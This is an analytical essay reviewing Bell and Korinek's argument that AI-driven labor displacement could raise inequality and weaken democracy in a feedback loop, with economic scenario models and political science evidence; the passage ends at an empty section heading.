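# Stephanie Bell and Anton Korinek's "AI's Economic Peril": automation, inequality and democracy

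## The essay, its authors and its argument

*AI's Economic Peril* is a short essay by Stephanie A. Bell, a researcher on AI and work, and Anton Korinek, an economist. It appeared in the Journal of Democracy in October 2023 (volume 34, issue 4, pages 151–61). Bell and Korinek argue that artificial intelligence may widen economic inequality, that inequality weakens democratic government, and that a weakened democracy then lets inequality grow further. They think governments and companies can still prevent this, and they propose reforms.

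The essay came out within a year of ChatGPT's release, as one of six in the *Journal of Democracy* symposium "Will AI End Democracy?" (2023). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, wrote about superhuman AI that nobody can reliably control, and Tom Davidson about AI systems that pursue objectives of their own. Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner wrote about misinformation, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts about the advantage autocracies get from gathering data in democracies, and Aviv Ovadya about how to rebuild democratic institutions for a world with AI. Bell and Korinek wrote about jobs and incomes. The danger they describe can arise even when AI systems work exactly as their buyers intend and no user is hostile.

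### The authors

Bell works at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies, civil society groups and others together to agree on responsible ways of building and using AI. She was a senior research scientist there in 2023 and is now its Chief Programs and Insights Officer, a role that was new when her appointment was announced. Her research has focused on the workplace. The Skoll Foundation's biography of her mentions a report for which she asked workers around the world about their experience of AI on the job. It also mentions a set of guidelines she co-led, which includes a tool for assessing how an AI system will affect jobs. According to her OECD biography, she had earlier led teams at the consultancy McKinsey on the future of work and on retraining.

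Korinek is a professor of economics at the University of Virginia, and in 2023 he was also a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He spent his early career on financial crises and turned to AI in 2015, according to Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026). Several of the essay's themes match papers that Korinek lists on his website: one with Joseph Stiglitz on steering technology so that it complements labor, one with Jai Vipra on why a few firms tend to dominate the market for large AI models, and one with Megan Juelfs on what a society should do if AI makes human labor redundant. The essay extends that work to democracy.

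Korinek now heads research on transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic describes him as on leave from his professorship. The post gives him an interest in the essay's subject, because Anthropic sells systems that can automate office work, and taxes on automation or rules against market concentration (a few firms holding most of the market for AI) would directly affect its business. However, he co-wrote the essay before he took the post, and an AI company would not obviously want the watchful antitrust enforcement the essay calls for.

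### The terms

Suppose a call center pays its 100 agents $6 million a year in wages, and another $4 million goes to the owners. The labor share is the fraction of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. Economists usually measure it for a whole country, but for this business it is 60 percent.

Now the owners bring in an AI system that answers calls by itself, and they dismiss 80 agents. Using a machine to do a worker's task is called automation, and the agents' loss of work is called labor displacement. Wages fall to $1.2 million. If customers keep paying the same amount, the other $8.8 million goes to the owners and the firm that supplies the AI, and the labor share drops to 12 percent.

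The owners could instead have bought a system that finds the caller's account and suggests an answer while the agent talks to them. Using AI to make people more productive at a task they still do is called augmentation, or complementing workers.

Augmentation describes what a tool does to the work, but its effect on employment and pay also depends on demand. Suppose an AI assistant lets each of 100 call-center agents handle 25 percent more calls. If the number of calls stays the same, 80 agents can do the work of 100, and 20 people may lose their jobs even though no machine answers the phone. If better service brings in more callers, all 100 may stay and may even earn more. Demand therefore matters a good deal for any policy that relies on augmentation to protect workers.

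Governments can redistribute income after it is earned, by taxing owners and paying transfers to workers who lost their jobs. They can also steer AI before then, by deliberately influencing which systems firms develop and use, for instance by funding research on AI that assists workers rather than AI that replaces them. Bell and Korinek want steering in the short term and see distributing the gains from AI as a longer-term task.

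### The argument, premise by premise

Bell and Korinek summarize their argument in the journal abstract and in an executive summary for Brookings, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024). The premises below come from those two summaries, not the full essay.

1. AI may lower the value of human labor and concentrate the gains. Firms need fewer people for some kinds of work, and the income from the new systems goes mainly to those who own them.

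2. This raises inequality. The owners of AI and of other capital pull away from people who live on wages.

3. Inequality weakens democracy. Bell and Korinek name four channels: more influence for elites, corruption, populism and public discontent.

4. A weaker democracy permits more inequality. Ordinary citizens have less say over taxes, social spending and labor law, so the gap widens again. This return path turns a chain of causes into a feedback loop.

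5. Policy can interrupt the process at several points. Steering, tax reform and stronger unions would act on what AI does to workers, antitrust enforcement and redistribution on who gets the gains, and political reform on how far money turns into power.

In the Brookings summary, Bell and Korinek say inequality could worsen if the gains from AI go to a narrow group while human labor loses value. Either condition could occur without the other. Labor could lose much of its value without a rise in inequality if everybody owned a similar share of the machines, and the owners of AI could become enormously rich while wages also rose, only more slowly. The harmful combination does not require mass unemployment. Bell and Korinek treat technological unemployment (a lasting shortage of jobs because machines do the work) as a further possibility that would call for more sweeping reforms.

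Bell and Korinek are tentative about the economics of their argument and more confident about the politics. In the abstract, they write that AI's labor-market effects "may aggravate inequality" and that the tie between inequality and democracy "may trigger a feedback loop". The Brookings text has the same hedges, though it opens by stating flatly that AI is "poised to fundamentally reshape labor markets". On the politics, Bell and Korinek write without hedging that "high inequality corrodes democratic institutions" and that a weakened democracy loses the power to rein inequality in. They therefore express doubt mostly about whether AI will produce the inequality, and treat its harm to democracy as settled, or at least settled enough for a summary. A reader who accepts their hedged claims about AI can still reject the conclusion by disputing that inequality harms democracy.

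The two texts also differ slightly on how politics affects the economy in turn. In the abstract, the damage to democracy leads to "policies that further increase inequality". In the Brookings summary, a weak democracy only loses its ability to push back with progressive policies. The abstract makes the stronger claim, because a government has to widen the gap itself, for example by cutting taxes on large fortunes. The Brookings version is easier to defend and is still enough for the loop, since the government only has to let AI widen the gap.

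If the loop did get going, a sudden shock such as large-scale displacement by AI could speed it up. The loop might settle into what Bell and Korinek call a new equilibrium, with much larger income gaps and a weaker voice for ordinary citizens. The word "equilibrium" implies that this condition would not correct itself once the shock had passed. That is a stronger claim than saying that AI will make democracies somewhat less equal and somewhat worse governed, which would follow from the first three premises alone.

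### Why this is not the deepfake problem

Bell and Korinek distinguish the threat they describe from deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and misinformation. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) helps place this threat by dividing AI's effects into three kinds: epistemic effects on what citizens know and believe, material effects on the machinery of elections and government, and foundational effects on the principles and conditions that democracy depends on. Misinformation is an epistemic problem. The paper discusses inequality and concentrated wealth as foundational effects, which are more diffuse and longer lasting.

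Bell and Korinek give the example of a fake video that circulated on election day in Taiwan in 2024, in which a former rival seemed to endorse one of the candidates. A fake like that works only if people believe it, so fact-checkers or a reliable label on synthetic video could reduce its effect. But even if every voter were perfectly informed, the call center's owners would still have more money to spend on lobbying than before, and the agents they dismissed would still have less income and more reason to be angry. Better information might help those agents understand what is happening, but it would not restore their wages or bargaining power.

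The two risks also differ in speed, since a deepfake can do its harm in an afternoon, while the economic process would take years. Dean Jackson and Samuel Woolley, who study technology and political communication, discuss the 2024 elections in *Os reais perigos da IA para a democracia* (2026), the Portuguese edition of *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025). They judge that events supported those who had expected cheap AI content to be of little help to propagandists. The internet was already full, and people need no sophisticated technology to be persuaded of what they already believe. They conclude that attention should move to slower dangers, including inequality. This is a fair reason to look at the economic argument, but it doesn't support that argument, because an election year without a deepfake disaster isn't evidence about wages.

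The two problems are also connected. Summerfield and colleagues point out that populist parties can exploit the sense that the political process is rigged, and they report fears that AI will strengthen that sense by increasing inequality. People who feel cheated would presumably be more receptive to misleading content. Bell and Korinek's proposed political reforms include AI systems designed to make public debate less polarized. But the risks have different causes, so solving one would leave the other in place.

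### Reception

The Brookings summary came out on March 14, 2024, five months after the essay. It reached a policy audience, and its title mentions the threat to democracy, which the essay's title leaves out.

The *Journal of Democracy* later reissued the essay in a free online collection, *Safeguarding Democracy for the AI Era*. The collection is undated but includes an essay from October 2025, so it appeared then or later. Its editors opened with the news that thousands of workers had lost their jobs the week before, dismissed by chief executives who anticipated large changes from AI. No essay in the collection fits that news better than Bell and Korinek's, but it was not singled out by the editors, who included all six essays from the 2023 symposium among their ten. The layoffs reflect what executives expect from AI, and those expectations may or may not prove correct.

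Two later works demonstrably cite the essay, and one of them is by Korinek. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, refers to it where he discusses social and political stability, the third of eight challenges he sets for policymakers. The surrounding argument starts from a much bolder assumption than the essay's "may". For the sake of clarity he takes it as given that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, will arrive in the foreseeable future, and that capable robots will follow soon after. He writes the economy of the industrial age as

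$$Y = A F(K, L)$$

where output *Y* depends on technology *A*, capital *K* and labor *L*. Labor is scarce in that economy, so wages rise as technology improves. With general AI the formula becomes

$$Y = A F(K, L + M)$$

where *M* stands for machines, that is, computing power and robots. Because *M* is simply added to *L*, a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker, and since firms can always build more machines, labor stops being the bottleneck. This is the claim that AI devalues labor, pushed to its limit. Korinek thinks the policy challenges point in the right direction even if full general AI does not arrive soon. But the citation shows him building on his own work, and it would be a mistake to count it as independent support.

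The other citation comes from outside authors, Jackson and Woolley, who credit Bell and Korinek with the idea that a wider gap between rich and poor could turn democracies into corrupt oligarchies, which could in turn provoke deeper populist reactions from citizens fed up with closed and unfair elites. They add in their own voice that democratic decline and inequality reinforce each other until, in the worst case, only an economic collapse or a civil conflict breaks the pattern. They adopt Bell and Korinek's argument without testing it. Summerfield and colleagues, whose review covers much of the same ground, cite the symposium essays by Kreps and Kriner and by Ovadya but not this one.

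Direct criticism of the essay is hard to find, but this is only weak evidence in its favor, because few specialists may have examined it closely. Many economists doubt that AI will displace workers on a large scale, and political scientists disagree about how much inequality endangers democracy. They were responding to other work, but their objections apply to some premises that Bell and Korinek share with a wider literature.

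## How AI could raise inequality

Bell and Korinek start from the premises that AI may lower the value of labor and that the owners of capital would then grow richer relative to people who live on wages. Job losses, falling wages and a falling labor share can each happen without the others, though debates about this often treat them as one change. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labor share, so if a worker produces $100,000 a year and the labor share is 60 percent, the average wage is $60,000. Suppose AI raises output per worker to $125,000 while the labor share drops to 50 percent. The average wage rises to $62,500 and nobody has to lose a job, but capital's income per worker rises from $40,000 to $62,500.

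A new technology can also raise inequality in two ways, which Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) described in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, six years before the essay. The first is displacement, in which an innovation changes employers' demand for different kinds of labor and capital, and therefore what each of them earns. The second is the innovators' profit. Unless rivals can enter the market freely, a successful invention earns more than it cost, and the surplus goes to the owners of the firm that made it. Wage and employment figures can show whether displacement is happening, but they give little information about who collects the profits.

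### A model of displacement

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how displacement would work. In its model, AI affects only cognitive jobs, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, which about 62 percent of American workers hold. The rest do work such as construction, cleaning or driving. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, so Anthropic's commercial interest in the subject is relevant here too.

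The central quantity in the model is net displacement, the share of labor's tasks that moves to machines after counting any new work for people:

$$\text{net displacement} = (1-\rho)\,\psi\,m\,d$$

Here *m* is the share of tasks that AI affects, and *d* is how much of the time firms use AI for those tasks. Their product is the share of all tasks that AI performs or helps to perform. AI automates a fraction *ψ* (psi) of that work, and people do the rest with AI's help. The last term, *ρ* (rho), is the number of new tasks for people for each task automated.

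In the most extreme of the paper's three scenarios, AI affects half of all tasks by 2030 and firms use it for 60 percent of those, so *md*, the share of all tasks for which firms use AI, is 0.30. AI automates nine tenths of these tasks and no new tasks appear. Net displacement is therefore 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27, meaning that 27 percent of labor's tasks move to capital.

This lowers the labor share from 60 percent of national income to about 45 percent, roughly as follows. Workers lose tasks that earned them 27 percent of labor income, or about 16 points of national income. AI does the same work for less than half the cost. Buyers then want about 50 percent more of it but still spend a third less on it than before, about 11 points. That money goes to capital, raising its share from 40 percent to about 51 percent. The rush to install machines also makes capital scarcer, so its owners can charge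 more for it, which adds nearly 4 points and brings capital's share to about 55 percent.

There are three scenarios for 2030. The "no-AI path" is the course the economy would have taken without AI, with a labor share of 60 percent and unemployment at 3.8 percent.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tasks done with AI (*md*) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part automated (*ψ*) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
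| New tasks per task automated (*ρ*) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Net displacement | 1% | 6.75% | 27% |
| GDP, compared with no-AI path | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Average wage, compared with no-AI path | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |

These scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The model leaves out robots and politics. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, lists criticisms from economists who reviewed a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. Some doubted that jobs exposed to AI would shrink at all.

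Net displacement depends heavily on how quickly new tasks for people appear. According to research that Korinek and colleagues cite, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987, then appeared at about half the rate of automation over the next thirty years. The extreme scenario departs from this history by assuming no new tasks. If they appeared at the more recent rate and the scenario's other assumptions stayed the same, net displacement would be 13.5 percent instead of 27 percent.

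The average wage rises in all three scenarios, but in the extreme one, pay in cognitive jobs ends up 11.5 percent below the no-AI path and pay in other jobs 34 percent above it. Pay in these other jobs rises because AI makes the economy richer and there are too few electricians and nurses' aides to meet the demand. Displaced office workers can't move into these jobs quickly, and 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

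AI can lower those workers' pay or put them out of work, depending on how fast wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, cognitive workers' pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, their pay would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent would be unemployed. AI could therefore harm workers even if unemployment stayed low.

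### A smaller share of a larger economy

In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) objects to reading a falling labor share as a loss for labor, citing Korinek and colleagues' own calculation. In their extreme scenario, workers get 45 percent of an economy 1.32 times as large as it would be without AI. Since 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI.

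Tabarrok is right about this, and it counts against any simple claim that AI will impoverish labor. But Bell and Korinek's second premise is about the gap between owners and workers. In the extreme scenario, total labor income is 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI and capital income is 81 percent higher, so nearly all the gain goes to capital. Among workers, the cognitive group's total wages fall by 31 percent, and the other group gains nearly the same amount.

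Tabarrok acknowledges the split between workers but thinks it is easier to deal with than Korinek and colleagues suggest. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, and they say no transfers on that scale have ever followed a technological change. Tabarrok replies that much of the adjustment can happen without anyone changing careers, as when an accountant retires and a young person who might have become an accountant trains as a nurse. This seems plausible over a generation, but Tabarrok concedes that it would make little difference by 2030, when the model ends.

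Tabarrok also proposes shifting taxes from labor to consumption. He argues that in the long run, workers' share of consumption tends to match their share of income. If that share is 45 percent, then for every dollar of tax moved from wages to consumption, workers save a dollar in wage tax and pay 45 cents more in consumption tax. Moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would leave them better off by 2.75 percent of GDP. But the relief would go to everyone with a wage, including the electricians whose pay had already risen by a third. A laid-off accountant would get no relief, having no wage to tax, and would pay more in the shops. Tabarrok accepts that unemployed people would still need payments.

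He cites two precedents for such payments: US unemployment benefits in 2020, at about 2.5 percent of GDP, and Britain's compensation to slaveowners after abolition, at roughly 5 percent. They show that governments can find large sums quickly, but both are well short of 9 percent. The British compensation is also an odd model for helping workers, because it was a single settlement that went to slaveowners rather than to the people they had enslaved.

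AI could also reduce total labor income. It needs chips and data centers, and if builders cannot add them quickly, the owners of existing ones can charge more and less of the gain reaches workers. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital expands fairly easily, more so than past saving rates would imply, reasoning that computing equipment takes only a year or two to build and attracts investment from all over the world. When they instead assume that capital expands slowly, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent lower than it would be without AI.

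Less powerful AI can also produce a bad result. Korinek and colleagues consider a case in which AI is as capable and widespread as in the substantial scenario, but mostly replaces workers, creates no new tasks and runs into scarce capital. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, while labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Protecting cognitive workers' income would use up 84 percent of the economy's gain. Economists call this kind of AI "so-so" technology because it is just good enough to replace people but saves too little to make up for their lost wages. So mediocre automation may be worse for total labor income than highly capable automation.

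The model is less informative about inequality between households, because it gives everyone within a group the same wage and does not track who owns the capital. Managers and professionals tend to earn more than cleaners and farm workers, so the extreme scenario could narrow some pay gaps. Overall inequality would depend on how widely people own shares and other capital, and on whether the gains from ownership outweigh the narrowing of pay gaps.

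### Profits in a few firms

Korinek and colleagues assume perfect competition, in which every task sells for what it costs to perform, so their results cover displacement but leave out extra profit from market concentration. In the earlier call center example, a supplier with no serious rivals could charge nearly as much for its AI system as the call center used to pay the dismissed agents. The agents would lose their wages, callers would not get lower prices, and most of the saving would go to the supplier's owners.

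Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a November 2026 speech that continued competition could make AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as the internet became, and spread the gains widely, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Without that competition, he said, the gains could flow to the owners of a handful of winning companies. IANS's *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026) reported that Barr thought competition had so far kept access to AI relatively broad.

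Falling prices give the hopeful view some support. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, estimate that the quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024, which has clearly benefited buyers a great deal. But a chipmaker can cut the price of computing power every year and still keep a wide margin, so falling prices don't show who gets the profit. By contrast, *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's current computing needs have already made capital more concentrated.

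This evidence is weaker than the evidence on jobs. Barr was describing what might happen, and cheap chips and heavy investment don't show how much profit the leading AI firms will keep once the market matures. Competition would not remove the risk of workers being displaced, because cheaper AI gives more employers a reason to use it.

### What has happened so far

Studies of employment have reached different conclusions. Luduvice and Pinheiro, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, describe two from 2025. In one, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. They controlled for shocks to whole firms, so a company doing badly overall should not explain the result. The decline is relative to a comparison group, which can happen even when total employment is growing.

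Aghion and colleagues found that firms which adopted AI tended to employ more people in total, even in occupations that researchers had classed as likely to lose work to AI. This association doesn't show that AI caused the higher employment, since growing firms may be quicker to buy new technology. Adopters could also be taking business from rivals who then cut jobs, which a study of adopters alone would miss. The two findings are compatible because a firm can grow while hiring fewer beginners for the work that AI does well.

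Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate how easily firms across the US economy can swap AI for a combination of skilled workers and equipment. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution is about 0.89. Because this is below one, the two are complements, and firms that get cheaper AI spend relatively more on skilled workers and their equipment. This is evidence against broad replacement of skilled workers, but 0.89 is not far below one, and above one cheaper AI would draw spending away from them. The estimate also comes from a period when AI had a weight in production of only about 2.4 percent, and AI that can do a whole job may not follow the same pattern. If the pattern did last, skilled workers would be among the winners, which could widen the pay gap between them and everyone else.

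In November 2026, Barr judged that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, but saw signs that AI was replacing labor in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. Korinek and colleagues also call AI's effects on the labor market muted. They say this could mean that its impact will stay small, or that a much larger change has just begun.

Bell and Korinek estimate in their model that AI affected 14 percent of tasks as of mid-2026, and they assume that firms used it for a tenth of those. On these figures, AI was involved in only about 1.4 percent of the economy's work, too little to expect a big effect on national employment. The model's three scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so calm labor statistics in 2026 are weak evidence against Bell and Korinek's argument.

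The labor share, by contrast, has reached record lows. Wages and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. Another official measure is also at a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

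Neither number is comparable with the model's 60 percent, which is a conventional round value for the United States. Comparing 49.6 with it would wrongly suggest that the extreme scenario was already more than two thirds complete. The record low hasn't come with mass layoffs. International Business Times reported at the same time that weekly claims for unemployment benefits had dropped to their lowest in decades. But Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that compensation in the second quarter was flat or slightly down after inflation.

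Economists disagree about how much of the fall is due to AI. S&P Global (2026) calls AI a leading contributor since the pandemic and quotes an economist at the credit union Navy Federal as saying that companies are investing heavily in AI and that the returns go largely to shareholders. Daco thinks the productivity gains behind the split between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. GDN Online attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker unions and globalization.

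The timing supports Daco's view, since most of the fall in the labor share came long before ChatGPT. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the labor share of nonfarm business income was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. AI could have contributed to the latest fall, to 53.7 percent in early 2026 and 52.8 percent in the following quarter, but its contribution in the model is small. If AI is involved in 1.4 percent of work, it would have lowered the labor share by less than one percentage point, even under the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation and new tasks.

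## How inequality could weaken democracy, and the reverse

Even if AI widens the gap between owners and workers, Bell and Korinek's argument also depends on inequality damaging democracy and on a damaged democracy letting inequality grow further. The 2026 model that Korinek built with colleagues leaves politics out, so it tests neither claim. The relevant evidence comes from political scientists, and much of it concerns inequality in general, or industrial robots, rather than AI.

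### Inequality and democratic erosion

Rau and Stokes (2024) ran the broadest test in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, which covers 92 democracies from 1995 to 2020. They looked for erosion, in which an elected leader gradually weakens the institutions that hold the government to account. They counted a country as eroding only if expert ratings showed a decline in both the checks from courts and legislatures and those from voters, journalists and civil society. Twenty-two countries met this standard, and their spells of erosion lasted nine years on average.

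Rau and Stokes compared these spells with each country's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all the income. In their simplest model, a country as equal as Sweden (26.4) has a 4 percent chance of being in a spell of erosion in any given year. The chance is 8.4 percent for a country as unequal as the United States (38.4) and 31 percent for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data.

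On these figures, the Gini would have to rise by about ten points, a large increase, to double the odds of erosion. The political scientist Carles Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, puts the Gini of North Atlantic economies at 50 or more in the late nineteenth century and about 30 after the middle decades of the twentieth, so a fall of twenty points took generations. If AI added three points to the Gini in the United States, the yearly chance of erosion would rise from 8.4 percent to about 10 percent.

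These are correlations, and unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways. Rau and Stokes controlled for national income, political polarization, the age of the democracy and the quality of its bureaucracy, and inequality still predicted erosion. They also compared each country with itself at other times, which rules out fixed features such as colonial history as the explanation. This comparison is the most relevant to AI, which would change inequality within countries. But it uses only the countries where erosion began or ended, about two dozen cases, and it can't rule out an event such as a financial crisis that both raises inequality and brings a strongman to power. Overall, the association is solid, but the evidence that inequality causes erosion is decent rather than conclusive.

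### Influence of the wealthy

Bell and Korinek's first channel works only if the owners of AI spend some of their new income on politics and that spending pulls policy away from what most voters want. The spending seems likely. Boix reports that the richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of all federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012. In the 1980s these donors gave about as much as trade unions, and by 2012 they gave four times as much. The Supreme Court loosened the limits on political spending in 2010, so growing inequality may not explain the whole increase.

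It is harder to show that the money changes policy. Boix cites Larry Bartels's finding that members of Congress hold views closer to those of their wealthy constituents than to those of their poor ones. Donations could explain this, but so could the fact that many members are wealthy themselves.

AI could also give its owners influence that does not depend on donations. Taxes on employment supplied 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* If AI replaced much human labor, governments would have to raise the money from capital instead, and perhaps from a handful of AI companies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) expects governments to strike a deal that gives these companies a say in how the money is spent. This is plausible, though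 a government able to collect that much tax from AI companies would also have considerable power over them.

### Corruption

Corruption has the least evidence of the four channels. AI would have to lead officials to use their positions for private gain, or to let companies write the rules meant to restrain them, more often than they otherwise would. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* comes closest to showing this. It argues that heavy investment in computing has increased the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of its own regulators, but this doesn't establish that capture has occurred. Boix similarly warns that AI's owners could push for laws that keep rivals out, though doing so openly would be ordinary lobbying.

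Rau and Stokes can't fill the gap, because their list of eroding countries leaves out cases where accountability declined without a power grab by the leader, and most of those cases involved corruption scandals. They do suggest another way corruption matters. Leaders who attack courts and legislatures can tell voters that little is lost, because these institutions are already corrupt, and this can work whether or not it is true, as long as voters believe it.

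### Populism

AI would weaken democracy through populism only if it hurt people, those people then preferred a leader hostile to democratic institutions over a party that offers ordinary redistribution, and that leader won and attacked those institutions.

Research on robots supports the claim that economic harm affects how people vote. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) estimated individual Europeans' exposure to automation from the kinds of jobs people held before robots arrived, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast their country installed robots. More exposed people supported the radical right more, even after controls for nativism, cultural traditionalism and globalization. A country's robot purchases could reflect its economic troubles, so in an earlier version, *We Were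 The Robots* (2019), they predicted each country's purchases from the pace of installation in other countries, which makes a causal reading more credible. In that version, exposure also lowered people's satisfaction with democracy and their sense that they could influence politics.

AI may not repeat this pattern, because it threatens different voters. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) found that 62 of the 100 US counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. And the studies of AI and voting so far disagree:

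- *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* reports that workers in AI-exposed occupations across 26 European countries gave more support to the radical right, apparently because they trusted politics less and blamed migrants. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how people reacted to today's AI.
- Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, found the opposite in Western Europe. Exposed workers gave less support to the populist right, to the left and to redistribution, and more to the mainstream right. Lall's explanation is that they expect AI to raise their pay.
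- Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, compared US counties between the 2020 and 2024 elections. Where AI hiring was one standard deviation higher, the Democratic vote share rose by 3.4 percentage points.

The American result is suspiciously large, since one standard deviation is a change of only about 0.1 percent in the share of AI vacancies. If it is right, it is probably weak evidence about support for the left as such, because Democrats held the presidency and the swing came mainly from moderates who thought the economy was doing well. Voters who reward a government for AI jobs would presumably also punish one for AI layoffs, which are what Bell and Korinek worry about.

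How voters react may also depend on what parties offer them. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. The largest group, 37.5 percent, expected AI to replace workers' skills, cut wages and benefit only firms. Compared with people who expected AI to assist workers, Americans in this group were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, while Canadians in it were more likely to have voted for the left-wing New Democratic Party, which is close to the unions. Politicians have not yet made AI a major issue, and Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that it has not strongly polarized advanced democracies.

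### Public discontent

People can also lose faith in democracy without voting for a populist. They may stop taking part, or stop caring whether a government respects the rules. Dorrell points to Portugal, Greece and Spain in the early 2010s, where trust in political institutions declined as unemployment rose.

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) provides experimental evidence on AI. It begins with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy, but they may have been more pessimistic in general. The researchers therefore ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States, telling some participants that AI replaces labor and others that it creates work. Those told that AI replaces labor reported a greater loss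 of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with AI's future.

The experiments show that news about AI's effect on jobs can change trust. But they compare bad news with good news, so part of the gap may come from good news raising trust. They also measure what people report after a short message, and the effect may not last. None of them involves inequality. If believing that AI takes jobs is enough to lower trust, discontent could grow even in a country where incomes stayed as equal as before. That would support Bell and Korinek's worry about democracy but make inequality a less important part of the explanation.

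Money may not cure this discontent either. For *What is Work For?* (2026), Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a fifth of workers said they would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary to leave. Workers who expected AI to harm their industry were more likely to see the political system as "rigged", and the increase was steepest among those who valued work for its purpose, companionship or status rather than mainly for pay. Jacobs suggests this is one reason workers displaced by earlier technology drifted toward populists even in countries with generous welfare payments. The survey shows only a correlation, but if he is right, redistribution could narrow the income gap and still leave much of the anger.

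### How a weaker democracy could raise inequality

In a well-functioning democracy, inequality should partly correct itself. When income shifts to the top, most voters stand to gain from higher taxes on the rich, and parties compete to propose such taxes. Bell and Korinek's argument that weaker democracy can in turn increase inequality requires this correction to weaken, for example because politicians answer mainly to donors and leave the tax system alone.

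Carvalho describes a more drastic version. He argues that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries accepted welfare states and wider voting rights partly because they needed workers and feared strikes and riots. If AI and robots could do the work and AI surveillance could suppress unrest, elites would have little reason to keep these concessions. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and it depends on machines that can replace nearly all human labor.

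Democratic backsliding has not always made incomes less equal. Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador eroded democracy, and incomes became more equal while they governed. Rau and Stokes add that even right-wing leaders who erode democracy, such as Viktor Orbán and Narendra Modi, have favored more generous spending than rival right-wing parties. So a leader can weaken the courts and the press and still redistribute, sometimes to stay popular.

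The argument is ambiguous about what "weaker democracy" means. It can mean that a leader escapes the control of courts, journalists and elections, which is what Rau and Stokes measured. It can also mean that ordinary citizens lose influence over taxes and spending, which is what would let weaker democracy increase inequality in turn. Either can happen without the other. Lobbyists can block a tax on AI profits in a country with free elections and independent judges, and roughly the reverse happened under Morales. So good evidence that inequality leads to the first kind of erosion is not yet evidence for a loop.

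Rau and Stokes also doubt that their correlation arises because democratic erosion causes inequality. This strengthens their case that inequality leads to erosion, but Bell and Korinek's argument depends on causation in both directions. Erosion might still raise inequality over a longer period.

### What a loop would do

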